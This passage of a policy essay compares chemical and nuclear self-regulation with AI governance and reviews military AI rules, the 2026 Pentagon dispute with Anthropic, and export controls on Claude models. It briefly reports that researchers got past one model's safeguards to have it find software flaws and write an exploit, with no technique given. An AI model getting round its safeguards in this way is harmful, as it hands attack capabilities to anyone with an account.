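Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried harder to account for companies choosing whether to join. They used factors that should make a company more likely to join without otherwise affecting its pollution, such as having belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. They estimated that membership raised pollution by 15.9 per cent, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year. The exact figure depends on the debatable assumption that longstanding members of the association don't differ from other companies in some other way. But two studies with different methods both failed to find the improvement that the programme promised.

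The accident study found the opposite, but its headline reduction of 69 per cent needs more caution than it usually gets. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that members' plants had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants. The reduction appears only because the statistical model estimates that members would have had 4.31 without the programme, almost four times the rate at other companies. The result was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the study found no clear effect on fatal accidents.

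The model also estimates a larger reduction in accidents connected with the programme's codes or with chemical processes (5.75 per 100 plants) than in all accidents, which is another sign of imprecision. For both estimates to be right, the programme would have had to cause a lot of other accidents. The second method, which matched each member's plant with a similar plant outside the programme, gives a reduction of 0.66, or around 30 per cent, which is more believable and still worth having. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran value it at $180 million a year.

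If both results are roughly right, the difference between them makes sense, because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, injures its own workers and raises its insurance premiums, while many of the toxic emissions in the studies were legal and hurt mainly the neighbours. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran offer this explanation and add that managers can reduce accidents by paying more attention, but cutting pollution often means buying new equipment. The voluntary programme seems to have helped companies do little beyond what was already in their interest. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran recommend using such programmes to complement regulation.

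Even the safety benefit may not have lasted. The earlier *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) applied a similar method to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents. The programme may have helped mainly its early members, or other companies may have caught up.

The results on certification cast doubt on the idea that independent auditors are enough to fix a voluntary scheme. King and Lenox had hoped that outside checks would allow Responsible Care "to achieve its promise". A draft of the pollution study reported an improvement after certification, but the version that Vidovic and colleagues published six years later found none. One likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems, so a company with an excellent procedure for setting pollution targets could pass even if it set a weak target.

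Responsible Care did benefit chemical companies. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after Bhopal, an accident at one company harmed the others more than before, and that this effect shrank once the programme existed. Outsiders may have learned to tell careful companies from careless ones. But members were polluting at least as much as before relative to their competitors, so the programme may also have reassured people without good reason.

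### Nuclear power: peer review with a regulator behind it

Self-regulation in the nuclear industry has a much better reputation. American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, because they realised that an accident at one plant could close all of them.

INPO sends teams that include experienced people from other plants to watch how a plant runs. They judge it against detailed performance criteria that operators help write, although INPO has the final decision. In E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, a consultant says these reviews go well beyond those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. INPO keeps its reports confidential so that staff can speak frankly about mistakes.

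Confidential criticism is easy to ignore, and some members challenged INPO during its first five years. Senior executives then reviewed the institute and gave it more authority. If a plant doesn't fix a problem, INPO takes the matter to the company's board. A presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes that this pressure can lead to a change of leadership or a plant shutdown, and that INPO's rating affects what the plant pays for insurance. *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (Claims Journal, 2010) quotes executives who think the involvement of chief executives is the key. A chief executive will find it harder to dismiss 20 peers who know about the plant's poor rating and might suffer for it than to dismiss a safety manager's memo.

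However, INPO never had to rely on peer pressure alone. The NRC has a legal duty to check that plants are safe and can close one that isn't. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant by the late 1990s, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. They quote Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO, describing the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had made only two such disclosures in almost 20 years, but each member knew it could make another.

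Insurance is the other backstop. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers, every operator has to contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Careful operators can therefore have to pay for a careless one's accident. Devanney, a blogger critical of the NRC, argues that this made operators serious about inspecting one another, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. This argument favors private inspection over public inspection, but Congress created the incentive it relies on.

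It is hard to say how much safer INPO made the plants. A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time, and by 2010 they were running more than 90 per cent of the time. A plant that keeps shutting down usually has problems, so the increase is encouraging, but it isn't a direct measure of safety. Every operator joined INPO at about the time that the NRC was tightening its own rules, so there are no non-member plants from the same period to compare. Both INPO and the NRC also missed damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's thick steel lid.

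Some critics doubt that the regulator was much of a backstop. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, accused the NRC of letting known safety problems persist for years and concluded that the industry couldn't be trusted to regulate itself. If the group was right, INPO either achieved its results with less government help than its admirers think, or achieved less than they think. Because INPO's reports are confidential, outsiders can't easily tell which.

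After BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the co-chairman of the presidential commission on the spill suggested that oil companies might need an institute like INPO. Claims Journal reported that he wanted it in addition to strong federal regulation.

### What carries over to AI

These histories apply most directly to operators. A waterworks that lets an AI model set its chlorine dose still has the same regulator and quite possibly the same default passwords. If Congress required every large utility to practise taking over from its AI each month but let utilities certify their own drills, EPA's inspection results suggest that many wouldn't do them properly.

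Auditors under the White House accord don't yet have an agreed standard for assessing a developer's controls. Responsible Care's auditors had much the same problem, and neither pollution nor accidents fell measurably. The accord could do better if it required models to achieve certain results, such as never connecting to an unapproved address in 3,000 test runs.

AI changes much faster than power lines do. The grid's binding standards took effect in June 2007, nearly four years after the blackout. A developer that releases a new leading model every four months would release 11 in that time. Responsible Care's certificates last three years, so one earned by a developer at the end of 2023 would still have been valid this autumn, when the company would probably have retired every model the auditor examined. Detailed technical rules like those in the older industries would soon be out of date.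 TSA's position before the Colonial attack seems worth copying, because it already had the power to issue orders and so needed only three weeks to write one.

An INPO for frontier developers would in some ways be easier to run than the original, because there are only a handful of companies and each can suffer when another has an accident. But nuclear operators mostly served separate regions, used similar reactors and had few trade secrets, so an engineer from one plant could inspect everything at another. A Google team inspecting OpenAI's training methods would learn a great deal of commercial value. Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can punish one another, which was one reason the chemical association was so lenient with its members. And developers have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act, so a disaster at one doesn't automatically cost the others money.

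The older regimes also rest on the assumption that most accidents involve only one industry. Suppose a model used in many kinds of plant starts giving bad advice about a common type of valve, causing two near misses each in electricity, water, pipelines, chemicals and nuclear power. Each regulator sees two odd incidents and may reasonably blame bad luck, while someone who saw all ten would suspect the model. But these agencies mainly have power over operators, so even a regulator that identified the cause might only be able to warn its own industry, and the developer could keep selling the model to the other four.

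## Military and intelligence uses

When an army or intelligence service uses AI, the same government buys the model, uses it, writes the rules for its use and decides how much of the evidence to keep secret. The agencies that regulate water, power and chemicals are at least separate from the plants they inspect.

Fox News reported that the US military had confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the Iran conflict and had said that humans make the final decisions. Outsiders can't tell how much that assurance means, because it would be true whether reviewers had minutes or seconds for each target. If ten officers split 1,000 targets suggested by a model over a 12-hour shift, they have about seven minutes for each, which may be long enough to check it against other evidence. With 20,000 targets, they have about 20 seconds for each.

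Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew how a targeting system worked could fool it. But secrecy removes most of the pressures that keep a private operator careful. Households notice when their water stops, but someone an intelligence service has wrongly put under surveillance may never find out, and so can't complain, sue or call a journalist.

### Whom each instrument binds

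Several kinds of document govern military AI in the United States, and they differ mainly in whom they bind and who can change them.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can change it | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's ethical principles (2020) | Nobody by law; they guide Pentagon staff | The Pentagon's leaders | A January 2026 memo reinterprets "responsible AI" |
| Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Soldiers and Pentagon officials | The Pentagon's leaders | Major revision in January 2023 |
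| National Security Memorandum on AI (2024) | Federal agencies | The president | Trump has revoked the order behind it |
| Statutes | The government and companies | Congress | They require reports on autonomous weapons but don't ban them |
| Contract terms | The buyer and the seller | Both together | The Pentagon demands "any lawful use" |
| Company usage policies | Customers who accept them | The company, unless a contract fixes the terms | Anthropic refused to drop two limits |
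| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | No state by law | Any state can stop following it | 58 states by November 2024, without China or Russia |

The Pentagon adopted five principles in February 2020, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither these principles nor CISA's principles for plant operators specify who must be able to do this or how fast.

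Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must approve many new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent.

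An officer who fields a weapon without a required review breaks the department's rules and could end their career, but the leaders who issue the directive can rewrite it at any time. Congress's defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days. However, the Pentagon can report a change after it takes effect, and Congress has no veto. The act for 2025 requires regular reports through 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed.

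US policy on military and intelligence uses of AI can change quickly. The Executive Office of the President's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), which had a classified annex, told agencies to adopt AI for national security while protecting privacy and civil liberties. It carried out part of an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked three months after the memorandum was issued. Trump also told officials to review the policies that agencies had adopted under that order, so the memorandum's safeguards are insecure even where nobody has formally withdrawn them. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use".

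International declarations are weaker still. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, but no one checks whether the states that endorse it follow it. Those states agree, among other things, that senior officials should oversee the riskiest military uses and that people should be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

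Support has also shrunk at REAIM, a separate series of summits. About 60 states, including the United States and China, backed the call to action from the first summit, at The Hague in 2023. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, signed its declaration. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. A declaration that restrains only countries already inclined to restraint may still be useful to them, since allies need to operate together, but it doesn't protect them from anyone else.

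### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act is a binding law, but it doesn't apply to AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies and intelligence services. It also applies to the Act's bans, so an intelligence service may be able to use AI in ways that the Act forbids for a city council, subject to national law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

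The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. The Act doesn't apply to a model that a company builds to spot vehicles in drone footage and sells only to an army, but it does apply if the police later use the same model to watch a demonstration. A product that the company sells for both purposes from the start must also comply, although the army's use of it remains outside the Act.

The EU has two reasons for the exclusion. Its treaties leave national security to the member states, and, according to the Act's preamble, international law is a more suitable framework for regulating AI in military operations. These are reasonable grounds for the EU to stay out, but not for member states to have no rules of their own, and the Act doesn't require them to write any. South Korea's AI Basic Act also excludes defence, so two of the best-known binding AI laws cover AI used in power stations but not AI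 used for defence.

### The two limits Anthropic wouldn't drop

Because few laws directly address military AI, a supplier's contract can become one of the few written limits on it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail what happened when a supplier insisted on such limits.

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's policy for military users allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon didn't treat those limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

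In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but wanted to keep those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that lawmakers hadn't considered when they wrote existing law.

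A requirement that intelligence work be "lawful" may offer less protection than it used to, because AI could remove the expense that kept agencies from doing some things the law already allowed. Suppose an agency has lawfully obtained a file of public posts and purchased data on each of 250 million adults. An analyst who spends ten minutes on each file can read about 10,500 a year, so reading them all in a year would take about 24,000 analysts. If a model can read a file for one cent, reading them all would cost $2.5 million.

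Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is essential.

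Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain risk designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on non-military work. It was the first such designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal determination, his under secretary Emil Michael sent Anthropic new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

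### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of the law on the armed forces lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. Congress passed it in 2010, when lawmakers were worried about foreign sabotage of computer equipment, and the section defines the danger as an "adversary" subverting a system. Anthropic challenged the designation under Section 3252 in California, along with Trump's order and the ban on contractors. Challenges under the second statute, a 2018 law on supply-chain security, go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

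The California judge, Rita Lin, suspended the government's actions in the spring and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had punished the company without giving it a proper chance to respond. She also found that Section 3252 didn't allow Hegseth to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

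The evidence for a security risk was thin. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. According to the California court, Anthropic presented uncontradicted evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company, which Lin found to rest mainly on Anthropic's criticism of the government.

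The D.C. Circuit, however, refused in April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It weighed "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in early June, according to Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026).

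On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Because the statutes differ, both rulings can technically stand. They would let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own procurement but not make contractors boycott Anthropic altogether. Their reasoning is much harder to reconcile. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions are fair, but they also fit the models that the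 Pentagon buys from Anthropic's competitors, so if unpredictability is enough, a secretary can exclude almost any AI company.

Anthropic makes a similar argument in its 13 October petition for the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company warns that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. As of 20 November, the full court hadn't decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

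### Eighteen days of export controls

In June, the Commerce Department used a different power to force the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model that Anthropic had released on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks.

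Researchers at Amazon then got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. The department's order of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, even an employee in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

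The department stretched its existing powers in at least two ways. It had previously proposed to control a model's weights, and now it controlled the model itself. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had taken the opposite view of remote software in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the order went beyond the law.

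Private letters of this kind are common for chip shipments to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but an order covering every foreigner in the world had no precedent. The free-market R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the directive as the compulsory preclearance that Trump's order on voluntary testing had ruled out ten days earlier.

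The government had a serious worry, though. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and only safeguards prevent Fable 5 from doing the same. A complete bypass of those safeguards would have given anyone with an account these abilities. Mayer Brown, which criticizes the legal reasoning, accepts that public evidence supports the fear of foreign military use. A senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

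Anthropic disputes that this bypass was dangerous. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model tested, including one from a Chinese competitor, could write the same exploit. If that is right, the order only blocked capabilities that foreign intelligence services could already get elsewhere. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but other researchers who have the Amazon report could check it by running the same prompts.

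On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had added a filter that it said blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It had also promised the government early access to future models and quick notice of serious bypasses. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments", according to a Reuters report by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. Anthropic's commitments are therefore only partly voluntary.

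The government's two campaigns against Anthropic were also hard to reconcile. The Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems as a security risk, while the National Security Agency was starting to use Mythos, according to April news reports cited by the California court. Both agencies may have been right about their own needs, since a tool can be useful for finding flaws and unsuitable for a battlefield. But a company would have learned little from these actions about what the government required of it.

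### Were Anthropic's limits too weak or too strong?

People have drawn opposite lessons from the Pentagon dispute. One is that a company's usage limits are far too weak to protect the public. Anthropic's limits were only contract terms. It can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude or shut down a deployed model, so it would have had to learn of a breach from someone else and then sue. A later chief executive could drop the limits for a large enough contract. And if a company refuses to drop them, a rival can replace it. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater", though as the head of a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

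The other lesson is that a private company shouldn't limit what an elected government does within the law. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that the California ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Voters didn't elect Amodei and can't remove him. If Anthropic could forbid autonomous weapons because it thought them unsafe, another supplier could forbid aid to an ally because it disliked the ally.

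This argument is strongest against a supplier who wants to approve operations as they happen. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to phone them in real time if it needed an exception. If a ship detects a missile 30 kilometres away, travelling at 300 metres a second, the crew has 100 seconds to respond, which is too little time to get approval by phone. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage limits. A limit written in advance avoids this delay because the Pentagon can arrange a different defence before the ship sails.

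A company's refusal to sell is also not a veto when there are other sellers. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth told him that it had many. The objection to private limits would be much stronger if only one company had a model good enough for the job. That could happen, which is a reason for the Pentagon to keep several suppliers.

The people who hold these two views mostly disagree about Anthropic. They could agree on the broader question that a public body should set the limits, but they would then have to decide which one.

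### Orders from above or rules from outside

The government's case for leaving limits on military AI to the military's own chain of command is stronger than its case against Anthropic. An enemy can adapt in weeks, while Congress may take years to amend a statute. An enemy can also learn from a published limit what an American weapon won't do. And soldiers answer to commanders, who answer to a president whom voters can remove, so if an outside body could block an operation, there might be nobody clearly responsible if the operation failed.

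The Pentagon also has more expertise than most users of AI. It tests each new Claude model independently before approving it for operations, which few water utilities could do. The law of war and ordinary criminal law already apply to soldiers, whatever software they use.

The Pentagon's tests are good at showing whether a model does what the Pentagon wants, but they aren't designed to assess whether those aims are justified. The chain of command also lacks an independent check at the top, because the official who wants an exception to the directive on autonomous weapons may be a colleague of the one who can grant it.

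The events of 2026 also weaken the argument that the executive needs flexibility because it lacks power. It used two procurement statutes and an export-control statute against one company in four months, and threatened to use a fourth statute. Each gave officials power over a supplier without specifically limiting what the government could do with the supplier's model. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, add that any new AI law would achieve little if officials could bypass it with private export-control letters.

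Anthropic also wants a statute. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A statute would settle who decides, and the company would benefit from predictable rules, but it might dislike them if Congress wrote "any lawful use" into them.

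The case for a statute is much stronger for domestic surveillance than for weapons used abroad. Domestic surveillance threatens the people the government is supposed to answer to, and they can't easily detect it. It also doesn't require decisions within seconds, as missile defense can, so an agency can usually wait for a judge. If Congress thinks AI has made it too easy to assemble files on everyone, it can require a warrant for doing so, and that rule will still make sense after the models change.

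For weapons, Congress would probably do better to regulate the review procedure than the technology. It could put the two senior reviews into law and require the Pentagon to report every waiver to the armed services committees within days, in secret if necessary. A future secretary could still approve a bad weapon, but couldn't quietly abolish the reviews first. The military would remain free to choose sensors, software and tactics.

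Secret oversight has failed before. In 2013 leaked documents showed that the NSA had been collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. A special court had approved the programme under a statute, and the intelligence committees in Congress had known about it. In 2015 an ordinary appeals court held that the statute had never authorised it. Judges and legislators had seen only what the agency chose to present, and the special court normally heard no lawyer for the other side. Later that year Congress ended the bulk collection and told the special court to appoint outside lawyers in important cases.

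An overseer of military AI would need to see how the military actually uses the system, and some of the records already exist. According to the California court, the version of Claude that the Pentagon uses assigns and stores a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores. An inspector with a security clearance could read them and ask to see the prompts with the worst scores. This would let someone outside the chain of command check the military's use without revealing its secrets to the company or the public.

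## What compulsory rules cost, and the arrangements in between

Hiring an inspector to read the military's risk scores would cost the public little more than a salary. Binding rules for thousands of private plants, or for every developer of large models, cost much more, and opponents argue that much of the spending would not improve safety.

These opponents don't all want the same thing. In December 2025 the Trump administration sought a "minimally burdensome" national framework that would override some state laws, and its June 2026 order on testing ruled out compulsory licences, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry*. Londoño, the Cato Institute analyst, warned in the *Washington Examiner* against rigid rules that could "smother a fast-moving technology". But in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*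 (2026), he argues that a federal law could help consumers and industry if it replaced the states' laws. Clinton, of the Internet Security Alliance, would accept regulation that avoids duplication, passes a cost-benefit test and expires if it fails one.

Some opponents of licensing are also wary of voluntary schemes. ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) praises the June order for rejecting licences, but warns that voluntary review could still turn into gatekeeping that favours established companies. (ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, is an American research group.)

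The best argument against compulsory rules is that regulators may know too little about a new technology to write good ones. Citing the legal scholars Richard Posner and Cass Sunstein, ICLE argues that detailed rules often do more harm than good in that situation. This is theory rather than measurement, but the earlier shut-off example shows when it would be true. The shut-off costs $2 million a year and, if it works, prevents $10 million a year in expected harm. A regulator who has to decide before anyone knows whether it works should require it only if the chance that it works is above 20 per cent. If ten designs look equally good and only one works, requiring one of them at random prevents an expected $1 million of harm for every $2 million spent. It would be better to let plants try different designs and copy the one that works.

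If a failure would cost society $5 billion instead of $500 million, the same guess is worth making, because even a one-in-ten chance of picking the right design would prevent $10 million of expected harm a year. So the argument is strong for most uses of AI and weakest for the plants that could do the most damage.

### Rules that arrive late and then go stale

Scholars call the tendency of law to lag behind technology the "pacing problem" (Winter and Bullock, *Radical Optionality*). The EU's AI Act is a well-documented example. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and it won't fully apply until August 2028. The original proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models.

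Technical standards caused much of the delay. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, more than three years after the request, and the others are still under development. CEN and CENELEC aren't government bodies, and much of their expertise comes from industry, so turning general requirements into precise ones evidently takes a long time whether or not a government does it.

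Rules can also go out of date. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) reviewed several US security regimes and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity for *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the American research organisation RAND. They report that the Department of Homeland Security hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical sites in more than a decade, and that some sites found it no longer relevant.

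The chemical programme set goals and let each site choose its methods. This approach is meant to keep a rule from becoming outdated, but the guidance explaining the goals still did. A goal-based rule therefore also needs someone responsible for revising the guidance, or an expiry date that forces a revision.

### Paperwork, small firms and missing inspectors

A security expert told Mitch and colleagues that companies under rigid rules can treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise. That is one person's opinion, and a security manager they interviewed found the detailed rules for classified information easier to follow because they were clear. Better evidence comes from HIPAA, the American health privacy law. In 2024 an inspector general found that HIPAA audits were too narrow to assess how well organisations protected electronic health records.

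Voluntary schemes can have the same problem. The payment card industry runs its own security standard, and some of the scanning tools used to check compliance missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. The chemical industry's auditors made a similar mistake when they certified management systems without looking at pollution. The evidence supports checking results as well as documents, but it doesn't show that voluntary rules produce less pointless paperwork than binding ones.

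The burden on small firms is easier to estimate. The European Commission forecasts that compliance will cost €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). If that is right, a supplier that sells one dosing system to 200 utilities would pay at most €202 per customer, while a newcomer with four customers would pay up to €10,100 per customer. In the United States, start-ups with fewer than 50 employees report that security rules make it hard for them to enter defence contracting. Mitch and colleagues say that some have stayed out, but give no count.

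The EU has responded by letting all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management system, which it previously allowed only for the very smallest. This is reasonable for most products, but at a waterworks the danger depends on how many people drink the water, regardless of the software supplier's size. A public subsidy for a small supplier's testing would lower its costs without weakening the town's protection.

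The best-supported objection to compulsory rules is that there are too few inspectors to enforce them. HIPAA covers more than a million organisations. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of investigators fell by 30 per cent, at one point to 60, while complaints and breaches rose. At one inspection each a week, 60 investigators would need about 320 years to visit every organisation.

Understaffing can even push people towards less safe products. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, took so long to approve new providers that some agencies used unapproved services instead. Regulated companies can pay for more staff, though. Nuclear operators' fees cover most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget, and frontier developers could afford similar fees.

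### When jurisdictions disagree

Londoño argues that experience with other digital technologies shows that a regulatory patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Companies probably spend a lot working out which rules apply where, but nobody seems to have measured how much of that spending comes from differences between AI laws.

Rules that differ don't always conflict. California gives a developer 15 days to report a serious incident and New York gives it 72 hours, so a developer that reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines. It still has to work out which events each state counts as serious incidents. Rules do conflict when one authority requires a company to publish something that another requires it to keep secret. Differing rules are mainly a problem for developers and suppliers, because each waterworks serves a particular area and usually answers to the authorities there.

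Rules can overlap within a single jurisdiction too. Some European machines come under both the AI Act and older product safety law. The EU's 2026 amendment reduces this duplication by allowing the Commission to limit AI Act requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection, but the rules remain compulsory.

### Europe's infrastructure duties, and their delay

The AI Act's duties for AI that protects critical infrastructure include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days before that date postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products such as machinery, the deadline is August 2028.

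*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the delay to late standards, national authorities and assessment bodies, which made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". Lawmakers had little reason to exaggerate the flaws in their own law, so this is fairly good evidence that the original timetable was unrealistic. But the amendment gives no figure for the burden. It also cites "data" showing that a duty to train staff in AI was a burden on smaller companies, again without figures.

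The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only postponed the problem. The delay doesn't settle whether the Act demands too much. A company can legitimately complain about having to meet a requirement before there is an agreed way to meet it, but the requirement may still be a good one.

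The delay also meant that a supplier that spent money to be ready by August 2026 gained little over a rival that waited, and both may now doubt the next deadline. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the Commission's draft guidelines, most systems already in use by December 2027 will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities must make their systems comply by August 2030, but a private utility could install a system in November 2027 and never have to comply, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

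The infrastructure duties also cover less than their name suggests. Under the draft guidelines, a system used in water, gas, heating, electricity, road traffic or digital infrastructure counts as high-risk only if it is a "safety component" and the government has designated its operator as a critical entity. A safety component must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm. For example, an AI pressure sensor in a water system is covered, but software that forecasts electricity demand is not if other systems handle safety. Cybersecurity tools aren't covered either.

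It is hard to tell whether the waterworks' chlorine model would count as having a safety function. The amended Act ties a safety function to the supplier's intended purpose and excludes systems meant only for automation or better performance. A supplier might advertise its model as a way to save chemicals and claim that it has no safety function. A regulator could answer that a bad dose makes people ill however the model is advertised. If the town's utility isn't a designated critical entity, the infrastructure duties won't apply either way.

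CISA's voluntary principles, by contrast, apply to all of these systems. The narrower European scope may be sensible if independent safety equipment catches the model's mistakes, since it spares thousands of harmless tools from regulation. But the European rule protects only the plants it covers, and lawmakers had to narrow it partly because it was compulsory.

### Australia drops its guardrails

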